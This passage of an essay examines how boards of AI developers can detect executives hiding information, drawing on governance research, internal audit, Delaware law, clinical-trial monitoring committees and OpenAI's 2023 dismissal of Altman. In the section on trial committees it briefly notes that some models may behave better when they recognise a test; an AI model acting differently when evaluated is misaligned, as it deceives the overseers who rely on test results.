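Suspicion can also reduce what a board is told. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005, final version 2007), Adams and Ferreira start from the fact that most boards both advise the chief executive and monitor him. A board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, and it depends largely on him for that knowledge.

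The model runs in four stages:

1. Shareholders choose a board, which can be more or less independent of the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns something about a coming decision and chooses whether to tell the board. Some of the time the board learns it anyway.
3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how intensively to monitor. A more independent board finds monitoring less costly, so it does more of it.
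4. Either the board takes control of the decision and imposes its own choice, or the chief executive keeps control and the board only advises him.

A chief executive wants the board's advice but doesn't want to lose control. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira show that he will stop sharing with a board that is too independent, so shareholders can do better with a friendlier one.

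Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the board's advice and loses 10 if the board intervenes. If he shares a piece of information, he gets the advice, and the board intervenes with probability p. If he keeps quiet, he gets neither. Sharing therefore gains him 2 − 10p on average, which is positive only when p is below 20%. (In the original model, the board gives advice only when it leaves him in control, so the benefit is 2(1 − p) and the threshold falls to about 17%.) He will tell everything to a board that intervenes 10% of the time, but nothing to one that would intervene 30% of the time. The tougher board ends up intervening less often because it never learns of anything it would stop.

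Adams and Ferreira recommend friendly boards for the sake of shareholders, who benefit from good advice. A safety board is meant to protect the public, which benefits mainly from intervention when a model is dangerous. A friendly board that hears about every danger but rarely acts on one would do little for the public.

But the conclusion depends on the board leaving a silent executive alone. Suppose it intervenes 50% of the time when he shares information and 40% of the time when he does not. Sharing now raises his expected loss by only 1, and the board's advice is worth 2, so he shares, even though this board is much tougher than the one he withheld information from before. A board can therefore be strict and still well informed if it intervenes almost as often when the executive is silent as when he shares bad news.

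Adams and Ferreira considered a version of this, in which the board commits to punishing a chief executive who does not reveal what he knows. They doubted that it would work, because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. Punishing silence is a bad policy if there is a good chance that the chief executive has nothing to reveal. The same uncertainty protects the executive in Dye's theory, which suggests that both arguments are weaker when overseers know which facts exist. Those overseers can interpret silence correctly and punish it without the risk of punishing an executive who has nothing to reveal.

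The result also depends on whether boards have other sources of information. *Biased Boards* (2024), a later theoretical analysis, predicts friendly boards for chief executives who know much more than their directors, and mildly antagonistic boards where that advantage is small. In its model, boards are friendly because they lack information, so it predicts that they will be less friendly when they can easily acquire it.

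Adams and Ferreira's alternative is to split advising and monitoring between separate boards, as some European countries do, so that the chief executive can talk freely to his advisers. OpenAI formally has two boards, but nearly every Foundation director also sits on the Group's board, so he would be confiding in many of the same people who monitor him. On these numbers, he would volunteer nothing to a body that only monitors, because its advice is worth nothing to him. That body would need a right to information to learn anything from him.

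Real executives have motives that the model omits. They may tell the board about a serious danger because it worries them, or because they want the directors to share the blame if something goes wrong.

### Minutes, busy directors and lone insiders

Outsiders rarely see what happens in a boardroom, but for *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, including 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They recorded what each person said, and the researchers coded what the board did about each item.

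Much of what Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found fits the pessimistic view. Management gave the board only one option in 99% of decisions, and the board disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting, although the law barred him from being a director. One company they described lost a major strategic partner. The chief executive kept the directors informed while he negotiated with possible replacements, then chose the new partner himself and told them. The directors' only formal decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

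But directors can disagree a good deal before a vote even if they rarely vote no. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One board made its chief executive cut the budget. The other approved it after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence in him. Joseph Bower, whom Adams and Ferreira quote, thought that formally outvoting a chief executive amounted to firing him. If directors generally see it that way, they will settle most disputes in conversation, and we can learn little about how closely they are watching from how rarely they vote no.

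Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach themselves concluded that boards are active monitors. The directors asked for further information on 8% of the items and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to follow the chief executive. That is a respectable record for directors paid between $185 and $350 a meeting. It is still weak evidence about concealment, because the minutes only record matters that somebody raised and would look the same whether a problem was hidden from the board or didn't exist.

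One case from the study bears on concealment. A young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company from day to day. The board regularly received figures on the company's operations, and when these got bad enough, he stopped reporting them. The directors knew the figures existed, so they could interpret his silence. After many months they agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job. Several of them told him so, and he left for another company. The study does not establish that the missing figures turned them against him, and many months would be a long time to wait if the figures concerned a dangerous model.

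An executive who openly keeps the board at a distance also takes a risk. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled for three directors who had removed a chief executive partly because he had long resisted their oversight. The judge accepted that he was good at running the business and that they had not dismissed him over its performance. Directors can therefore act on obstruction without first proving what lies behind it. The ruling is less helpful against an executive who answers every question pleasantly but leaves things out.

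Research on directors' workload supports the claim that time matters. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006). Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and their chief executives' jobs depended less on performance. Busy boards with a majority of independent directors were no more responsive to poor performance than boards that insiders dominated.

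Companies do not choose their directors at random, though. A struggling company may only be able to attract certain kinds of directors, and a strong chief executive may prefer directors who are too busy to interfere. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010) warned in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* that a board's make-up and its actions influence each other, which makes simple comparisons hard to interpret.

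Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, avoided much of this difficulty by studying the deaths of directors and chief executives. After such a death, the surviving directors at that company may have to take on more committee work. Some of them also sit on the boards of other companies, which did nothing to cause the change. The share prices of those other companies fell when their directors' workload elsewhere went up, evidently because investors valued the directors' attention. This is better evidence that distraction does harm than the comparison of busy and less busy boards. It also implies that undistracted directors were doing some useful monitoring, which contradicts the most pessimistic version of the view.

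Researchers have studied directors' access to information less than the time they have. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) looked at American listed companies in the S&P 1500 index whose only inside director was the chief executive. Such boards have no other executive who could give the outside directors a different account. These companies tended to pay their chief executives more than expected and to perform worse, and they were more likely to commit financial misconduct. As with busy boards, a dominant chief executive might have caused both the board's make-up and the bad results. The effects were smaller where stock analysts and large investors were watching closely. That is reassuring for ordinary companies, but analysts study profits, and few could tell whether an AI developer had left out a safety test.

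OpenAI's board in 2023, by contrast, had several insiders. Sutskever's memo supports the idea that a second insider can tell outside directors things they would not otherwise hear. But he stayed silent for a long time before writing it, which shows that outside directors can't count on an insider to speak up promptly.

### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

After leaving OpenAI's board, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman wrote *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* for *The Economist* (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, with its nonprofit parent and its mission to benefit humanity, but that this structure did not work. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments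 must start building effective regulation. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman.

That is a large conclusion to draw from one company. OpenAI's structure was unusual, but half its directors were executives, and a developer with different rules might do better. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no financial stake in the company they help to control. Unlike Boivie and colleagues, Toner and McCauley are mainly concerned with commercial pressure, which can defeat directors even when they have all the information they need. OpenAI's directors did eventually find enough to act on, but the reaction of employees and investors undid their decision.

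Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, disputed the two women's account in the same magazine. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company they had found Altman highly forthcoming on all relevant issues. They also noted that ChatGPT ran on a model that had been available for more than eight months before its launch, which makes it less obvious that the old board needed advance notice of the launch.

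Nearly daily contact addresses the complaint that directors have no time, at least for as long as they can keep it up, and gives them many chances to notice conflicting accounts. It is less effective against concealment, because directors can judge how forthcoming someone is only about matters they know of. Taylor and Summers would have had the same impression of an executive who told them everything and of one who hid a few things well.

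A government regulator would face the silence problem too. It might not know which tests a developer had run, and a developer that fears regulators more than directors has even less reason to volunteer bad news. But a regulator can employ full-time inspectors, and a legislature can require companies to report certain facts and punish them for false reports. Toner had proposed similar measures in a TED talk shortly before the article appeared. According to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*, she called for incident reporting and outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". Both proposals assume that outsiders with the means can find out what a developer is doing. If so, a board with similar means might be able to as well.

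## The view that boards can detect concealment with their own information and staff

In 1972 Arthur Goldberg, a former justice of the US Supreme Court, resigned from the board of the airline TWA after it turned down his proposal for a staff that would work for the outside directors. Sommer (1974), a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in the speech *Directors and the Federal Securities Laws* that the idea met with prompt "repudiation in many quarters". Sommer also described two milder experiments. Texas Instruments made one outside director an "officer of the board", with resources to monitor the executives for the others. General Foods told an assistant secretary to get the directors whatever information they wanted, though executives could presumably still dismiss the assistant secretary.

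People who share Goldberg's view can accept most of what the pessimists say about directors' time and access. They think that boards miss things mainly because nearly all their information comes through one channel controlled by the chief executive, and that a company could build a second channel.

How much a board gains from a second source of information, such as its own staff, depends on how often that source turns up facts that management has hidden. Suppose management tells the board half of the material facts. If staff found half of the rest, the board would know 75%. If they worked mainly from papers chosen by management, they might find only a tenth of the rest, and the board would know 55%.

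Companies have mostly added independent directors rather than given boards their own information and staff. The proportion of independent directors on the boards of large American companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005, according to *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007). An independent director has less reason than an insider to protect the chief executive, but also sees much less of the company.

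### Board 3.0, the board suite and internal audit

In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) call the usual modern board "thinly informed" and short of resources. Their example is JPMorgan Chase, which grew from fewer than 10,000 employees in 1976 to more than 250,000 in 2017, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. They point out that these directors' main source of information other than management is the share price. Safety boards have no equivalent figure, so they need a source of information besides management more than ordinary boards do.

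Gilson and Gordon took their remedy from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, run them for some years and sell them. Each company typically has a board of no more than six, which may meet weekly. The firm's staff spend thousands of hours a year monitoring the company, and the firm's analysts can see the company's internal figures.

In the version for listed companies, a few mid-career directors would sit on a strategy review committee. A "strategic analysis office" inside the company would support them, and they could hire outside consultants. The company would pay for all this, and term limits would reduce the risk that these directors grew too close to management. Gilson and Gordon would set out the committee's authority in its charter and the company's bylaws, but they leave open who hires the office's staff and which files the staff may open. If the chief executive picks the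 analysts and decides what they see, the board gains staff but still depends on management for its information.

They would also pay these directors mostly in long-term shares, which makes sense for judging business strategy. On a safety board, shares would give directors a financial reason not to find test results that would delay a launch. A safety board could adopt the office but pay its members a salary instead.

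Nili and Kastiel (2017), in *Captured Boards*, proposed a "board suite", which is closer to what Goldberg wanted. According to LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017), a full-time "informational counsel" would request information from management, prepare it for the directors and assess whether it was complete. Nili and Kastiel compared this with the directors activist investors sometimes get onto boards. Those directors may be well informed, but most companies never have one, and they leave after a few years without passing on what they learned.

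Checking whether information is complete directly addresses concealment by omission. A counsel at an AI developer could keep a list of every test the company had promised to run, with due dates, and report the gaps. For the counsel to count as independent staff, the outside directors would need to choose her, set her pay and have the sole power to dismiss her. Because the money would still come from the company, they would also need to fix the budget well before any dispute. She would notice omissions and contradictions, but because she would get her information from management, she might miss a consistent set of false documents.

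Internal audit is the oldest of these arrangements, and most large listed companies and banks already have it. An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the chief risk officer, an executive who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of audit, who tells the board how far to trust what the risk officer says. Under the profession's standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit, but a finance executive often handles the team's budget and pay.

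According to Schuett, auditors at an AI developer could examine how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for. They could sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge optimistic interpretations. They could also attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its own safety framework or only completes the formal steps. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have a team of such auditors.

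In principle internal auditors may open everything, including data, systems and premises, and may question anyone. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what this would mean at a company whose model weights (the files that make up a trained model) are worth stealing. They sort the evidence into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide what. It is the least sensitive.
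- Procedural information, such as testing methods and system documentation, shows how the controls are meant to work.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people really do.
- Technical information, such as logs, test results and the weights themselves, shows what the systems did. It is the most dangerous to leak.

Auditors who see only the first two can confirm that a sensible rule exists, but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit bureau, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known security flaw unpatched until hackers exploited it. For AI developers, they favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The in-house auditors can keep the most sensitive material to themselves, and the outsiders make the findings more believable.

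Speed is a harder problem. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and a quick review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, and releases have since become more frequent. Even at the old pace, a developer would release about three models between annual audits, and a quick review would take up to half the time between releases. Auditors could keep up with the company's procedures, which change slowly, but probably not with each model. They could have software collect evidence continuously, but that costs more to set up and gives thieves another target.

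Schuett thought it difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. It would probably have helped with some incidents but not others. An auditor who compared the list of places where GPT-4 was running with the safety board's list of reviews would have found the Indian test, whatever anyone had told the directors. The startup fund had an owner on paper, so a routine check of directors' outside interests should have found it. But Altman's alleged remark about GPT-4 Turbo was spoken only to Murati, so an auditor would have heard of it only if she had mentioned it.

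### What Delaware law gives directors and requires of them

Directors of Delaware corporations already have a strong right to information. They may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. Judges have read this right broadly, and it generally covers even legal advice the company received while the director was serving.

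A director's right to demand documents is of limited use against concealment. It doesn't oblige an engineer to explain the documents or the company to run a test it has skipped. A lawsuit to enforce the right takes weeks at best and makes the director's distrust of management obvious to everyone. The right also ends when the director loses the board seat. Only directors have it, so trustees and members of a parent organization's committee need an agreement that gives them something similar.

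Documents can also overwhelm a director who has no staff to read them. An officer of one very large company told Sommer that at its board meetings, each director found a large stack of well-presented papers at his place. The chairman ran through the agenda while the directors leafed through the papers, and he usually finished about when they reached the bottom of the stack.

The law also requires directors to try in good faith to make sure that the company has a system for reporting legal violations to them. Shareholders can hold directors liable if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. This duty dates from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had decided in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors had no duty to go looking for lawbreaking, as Gilson and Gordon note.

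Few such claims survived until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and did not require management to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the minutes contained no evidence that the directors had been told. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream and that the directors had to make some effort to oversee it.

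A lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that management told the directors about safety only when it chose to. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges take the allegations as true, and neither decided that the directors had broken their duty. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

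The analogy with a company that sells only AI models is plain, and a safety board with no regular reports on dangerous capabilities would be taking a legal risk. But the duty is easy to satisfy. The reporting system does not have to work well or be independent of the chief executive, and the board doesn't need any staff. Directors who put safety on the agenda every quarter and listen to the chief executive's presentation have probably done enough, even if the presentation is false, as long as they believed it in good faith. *Caremark* claims have mostly concerned breaches of law. Judges have been reluctant to allow them against directors who misjudged a business risk, and it is unclear how they would treat a danger that no statute covers.

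The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a little more. Gomez and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether they handle the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board. Developers can still choose who does the assessment.

### Evidence from companies and banks

Researchers who compare boards usually struggle to separate cause from effect. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) reduces this problem by studying American rules, introduced after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, that forced some companies to add outside directors while others already had enough. Because the companies that added directors did not choose to, what happened to them afterwards is better evidence of what outside directors do.

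Duchin and colleagues found that adding outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to get and hurt it when information was hard to get. They judged the difficulty from measures such as how many stock analysts followed the company and how closely their forecasts agreed.

This study is the best causal evidence for the view. It also suggests that outside directors who can't learn much about a company may harm it, so making a safety board more independent without giving it information could backfire. Safety at an AI developer seems hard for outside directors to learn about. But the study measured business performance, not concealment. It also compared companies that already differed in how easy they were to understand, and didn't test whether hiring staff would help directors understand them. It is still a guess that an office of five analysts would make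 a hard company easy to understand.

Critics of independence rules argue that executives with something to hide can withhold information from independent directors. Ravina and Sapienza (2009) tested this concern in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* by examining directors' trades in their own companies' shares. A director who knew only what the public knew should do no better than the market on average.

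Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors made substantial gains when they bought shares in their own companies, and that over most periods the gap between their gains and those of the same company's executives was fairly small. Audit committee members did better than other independent directors at the same firm. They may learn from regular contact with auditors and internal figures, although companies may also put their best-informed directors on that committee. An earlier version of the study found that independent directors' sales beat the market before bad news and around restatements, when a company corrects accounts it has already published (Ravina and Sapienza).

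So directors generally know something about what moves the share price. But this is limited evidence that they can detect concealment and act on it. Some apparently sensed that the accounts were wrong and sold their shares, but we can't tell from their trades whether they did anything else about it. The gap between executives and directors was also wider at companies with weak governance, where we would expect more concealment. And a director can beat the market through a general feel for the business and still miss a fact that an executive has carefully hidden.

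The research closest to the proposals concerns risk officers and auditors. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for instance, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used confidential data on internal audit teams and found less management misconduct at companies whose teams were more competent and independent. This held after he accounted for the quality of the board and the outside auditor.

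Both results support this view, but both are correlations. A cautious bank will hire a powerful risk officer and also make fewer reckless loans, and the officer may have little to do with the loans. An executive who plans to cheat has good reason to keep the auditors weak, so weak auditing could be a result of misconduct as well as a cause. The researchers adjusted for what they could measure, but nobody can measure an executive's intentions directly. The banking study is also weaker evidence about independent staff than it seems, because a highly paid risk officer who sits among the top executives is part of management. The benefit may have come from the officer's standing with colleagues.

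### The trial committee that sees results first

In medicine, some overseers know more than the people they oversee. In many large clinical trials, the patients, the doctors and the company paying for the trial don't know who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee, a small part-time group of outside doctors and statisticians, watches for harm while the trial is running.

The usual procedure is as follows:

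1. Before any results come in, the company and the committee agree in writing when the committee will look at the data and what would justify stopping.
2. An independent statistician holds the list of who is receiving which treatment, and compares the groups at the agreed times.
3. The committee meets the company to discuss practical matters such as recruitment. The company's people then leave, and the statistician shows the committee the comparison.
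4. The committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. It does not tell the company more about the results than it must.

The torcetrapib trial shows what this can achieve. Pfizer's chief executive praised the heart drug to investors on November 30, 2006. Two days later the trial's monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients on the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug at once.

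Such a committee can also catch a misleading statement. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee had already seen newer data, so it could question the figure without an informant. Within a day it had written to the company and to US health officials with its concern that the figure was based on outdated data, and the officials made this public. AstraZeneca said it had used an analysis planned in advance, and two days later it published a revised figure of 76%.

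In an ordinary trial, the company chooses and pays the committee's members, which would look bad by the standards of boardroom independence. The arrangement works largely because the company cannot see how patients on the drug compare with the others, and so has nothing to hide. The company also has a strong reason not to interfere, because a regulator may reject the trial if the company looked at the results early, and it cannot sell the drug without approval. The committee's task is also narrow. It compares a few outcomes, such as deaths, in two groups that differ only by chance and by the drug, and its members have agreed beforehand what size of difference should worry them.

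AI developers lack most of these conditions. A developer can't wait until the end of training to see test results, because it needs them throughout to fix problems with the model. It also has no control group. Experts disagree about which tests matter and what score should stop a release, and a safety board has to monitor a whole company for years, while a trial ends after testing one question. Developers also don't usually need a regulator's approval that they would lose if an executive saw a result early.

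Schuett mentions that before a release, a separate team may test a model with questions its developers have not seen. If that team sent its results to the safety board and the executives at the same time, management could not delay or reword them. This would take almost no time, and the board would know when a result was due. The board would then no longer depend on management for the results of this final check. However, executives could still keep quiet about their own earlier tests, and some models may behave better when they recognise a test.

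### Captured staff, extra bureaucracy and unwritten decisions

The first worry about independent staff is that they won't stay independent. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside auditors as a complement. But outside auditors can also have reasons to side with managers. Gilson and Gordon give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron. When Andersen's head office disagreed with a client about the accounts, a regional partner whose pay depended on keeping that client made the final decision.

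Capture is more likely in AI because few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and the developers are the most attractive employers for those who do. An auditor who hopes for a research job next year will hesitate to embarrass the head of research. A safety board could hire auditors for fixed terms, forbid them from holding the company's shares, and pay them enough to accept a ban on joining the company for a year or two afterwards. Gomez and colleagues also raise the opposite move, in which an auditor who comes from the safety team may end up checking controls he helped design. He too needs a gap between the jobs. These rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

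A second bureaucracy also has drawbacks. Every interview with an auditor takes an hour from somebody who could be working on safety, and executives may come to treat the board's staff as opponents. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found a similar drawback when directors themselves did more monitoring. Where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees, companies manipulated their earnings less and were quicker to replace chief executives who performed badly, but the directors gave weaker advice on strategy. A safety board can accept weaker advice on strategy more easily than an ordinary board, since strategy is not its main job.

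The office doesn't need to be large, because it doesn't have to check everything. In the earlier example, an executive gained 10 by hiding a bad result and lost 60 if exposed, so any chance of exposure above one in six would deter him. Staff could exceed that chance by picking one in five of management's written safety claims at random and tracing each back to the original data, provided that they usually recognised a false claim. The calculation also assumes that an exposed executive loses the full 60, which won't happen if the board can't enforce its punishment.

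The most awkward objection is that executives who know the board's staff can read everything may write less down, settle matters in conversation and ask their colleagues to do the same. The board could then inspect the files but would find little in them. Adams and Ferreira predicted that a chief executive facing a tough board would withhold information from the directors. In this case, he would also keep it out of the record.

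The remedy is to require a signed review, naming the tests, the dates and the person responsible, before any model can be released. An executive who avoids written records then can't release a model. Much of the evidence at an AI developer is also hard to avoid creating, because training runs and automated tests produce timestamped logs. Staff who could read those logs directly would know that a test had finished on Monday even if nobody had written about it by Thursday, but they would not know what executives had said to each other about the result.

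## The view that boards can find out but cannot make a dismissal last

Some legal scholars think the board of an AI developer will find it harder to make a dismissal last than to uncover concealment. Even a board that learns everything it needs to know can fail, they argue, because employees, investors and suppliers of computing power can reverse its decisions. In 2023, having its own staff might have helped OpenAI's board build a stronger case against Altman, but it would not have given the board power over the employees who threatened to leave, or over Microsoft, which offered to hire them.

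### Employees and suppliers with a stake

The fullest version of the argument is in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for companies dropping their social commitments under market pressure. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a clean company from its many small shareholders, planning to raise profits by making it dirty. Each shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one person's shares will not decide the outcome. A board that wants to stay in charge will therefore make the company dirty before any bidder appears.

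OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening their shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Employees and big technology companies also hold equity in the two developers, so they want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they provide skills and computing power that the developers cannot do without. The article calls them "superstakeholders". A research team that objects to a board's decision can quit over a weekend, whereas an ordinary shareholder can sell or sue.

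OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake. Lightcap's estimate of $25 billion for their equity averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though it was surely spread unevenly. After Altman's dismissal, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the equity at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Thrive had campaigned for his return, as Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

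Microsoft's job offer meant that OpenAI's employees had much less to lose than usual by resigning. It also made each employee more likely to join the revolt if she expected others to. Suppose that OpenAI's equity would keep its value only if at least half the staff stayed. An employee who agreed with the board but expected most of her colleagues to leave would have done best to leave too, since her shares would soon be worthless and her team gone. The number of signatures on the employees' letter, which even Sutskever signed, therefore overstates how many employees thought the directors were wrong.

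Microsoft also ran the computers that OpenAI depended on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that, five months before the dismissal, Altman had said in an interview that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. Directors can take a threat like that seriously even if nobody carries it out. Anthropic has raised large sums from Google and Amazon, which also sell computing power. A developer that needs new money every year also cannot ignore what investors think of a dismissal, and those who invested because of the founder may leave when the founder does.

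*Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside OpenAI. It also suggests that the directors were so removed from the staff and from Microsoft that they misjudged how strong both were. This differs slightly from weakness, because a weak board that knew its position could have prepared or held back.

The article considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on how safe the company proves to be. Someone would have to measure safety, and a danger might appear only years after employees received the shares. Another possibility is to pay staff in cash and raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI requires. Staff could still quit under either scheme, so both would reduce their motive for a revolt more than their ability to stage one.

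Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, two weeks after Altman's return. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and that even creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. In a later article about Musk's lawsuit, he warned that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake. Constraining investors is difficult for a company that needs their money to keep going, because they can refuse to invest on those terms.

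### How companies do after a dismissal

Research on ordinary companies suggests that losing a chief executive doesn't usually wreck the company, so employees and investors there have less reason to resist a dismissal. In *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals*, Denis and Denis (1995) found that operating performance fell sharply before top managers were forced out and improved a lot afterwards. But outside pressure, such as from large shareholders or would-be buyers, led to these departures more often than the board's normal monitoring did, so many of the boards in the study had powerful outsiders on their side.

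Some of the recovery after a dismissal would have happened anyway. Suppose a company normally earns a 10% return on its assets, earns 6% in an unlucky year, and dismisses its chief executive. If its luck is ordinary the next year, it will earn 10% again even under a successor who is no better. This is regression to the mean, and anyone who simply compares returns before and after will credit the dismissal with the whole four-point gain.

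Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002) tried to remove this effect in a draft of *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*. They studied 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, and classified 16% of them as forced. They matched each company with others, nearly always in the same or a related industry, whose return on assets in the year before the change was within 10% of its own. Luck alone should have given the matched companies a similar rebound. The table shows the average change in return on assets, in percentage points, from the year before the departure to three years after it.

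| Measure | Forced departures | Voluntary departures |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Compared with the industry | +1.1 | No reliable change |
| Compared with matched companies | +1.3 | +0.9 |

On these averages, regression to the mean explains none of the recovery after a dismissal, because the gain is slightly larger when measured against matched companies than when unadjusted. But the median company that forced out its chief executive did not reliably outperform its matches, so a minority of strong recoveries probably accounts for much of the average gain. The sample contains only about 200 dismissals, and some lacked the necessary data. Huson and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the gains after forced and voluntary departures, so a company may benefit from a new chief executive however the old one leaves.

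Denis and Denis studied changes of chief executive between 1985 and 1988, when takeovers were unusually common. Huson and colleagues studied a longer period and found that improvements relative to the industry were largely confined to those four years, counting forced and voluntary departures together. In the version that Huson, Malatesta and Parrino published in 2004, companies improved more if outsiders dominated the board, if institutions such as pension funds held more of the shares, or if the new chief executive came from outside.

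There is also some evidence that the successors of dismissed chief executives make better acquisitions. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (Alexandridis, Doukas and Mavis, 2019) found that shareholders gained more from successors' acquisitions than from those of their predecessors or of the average chief executive. Regression to the mean could explain the improvement over predecessors, since boards often dismiss people whose acquisitions went badly. But it is a poor explanation of the above-average gains, because it would only bring a company back to the average.

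These studies measured business results, and only after dismissals that lasted. Boards that expected a revolt may never have tried to dismiss an executive. So we can't infer from the studies how OpenAI would have done under Emmett Shear, but they suggest that it is very unusual for a dismissal to threaten to destroy the company.

### When the old chief executive comes back

Chief executives who return to a company tend to do badly there. A study of 6,429 chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies between 1992 and 2017 found 167 cases in which a former chief executive came back (Fortune, 2020). The annual stock performance of those companies was 10.1% lower than under first-time chief executives, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs*. The gap was wider when the returning chief executive was a founder (Fortune, 2022).

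Boards often bring back a former chief executive because the company is in trouble, so he starts at a disadvantage. Fortune's *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (2023) makes this objection using figures from the data firm Insightia. The original researchers had partly answered it by comparing returners with other people hired in a crisis, and the returners still did worse. But a board that rehires a former leader may also have failed to find anyone else, and that comparison would not account for this.

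Little of this applies to Altman. One reason the researchers gave is that the business changes while the old leader is away, but he was away for less than a week. His return looks like a good financial decision, given what investors paid for the shares three months later, but that price isn't evidence of whether he had been candid. The effect on later directors is probably more important for oversight, because anyone joining the board knows what happened to the directors who dismissed him.

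### What happens to directors who fight

In 1998 the economist Vincent Warther published a model of a board in which a director who opposes the chief executive risks losing her seat if the others do not join her. Suppose she would gain 3 if a bad chief executive were removed and lose 7 if she voted against him and he survived. She should vote against him only if she thinks the chance of winning is above 70%. Several directors may each privately believe that he should go, yet all vote for him because none can be sure of the rest. Such a board looks passive for years and then acts suddenly once the evidence is strong enough. Sutskever's long wait for a majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman fits the model well.

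A director can also leave. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in 2017 that after independent directors left unexpectedly, companies' profits and share prices lagged, and the companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts or face a fraud lawsuit. The departures may have weakened the boards, but some directors probably expected trouble when they left. An outside director who stays through a scandal faces more meetings and may lose other board seats, while an executive in the same position has more reason to stay and repair the company. If the people who notice a problem tend to resign, the board loses a vote against the chief executive when it needs one.

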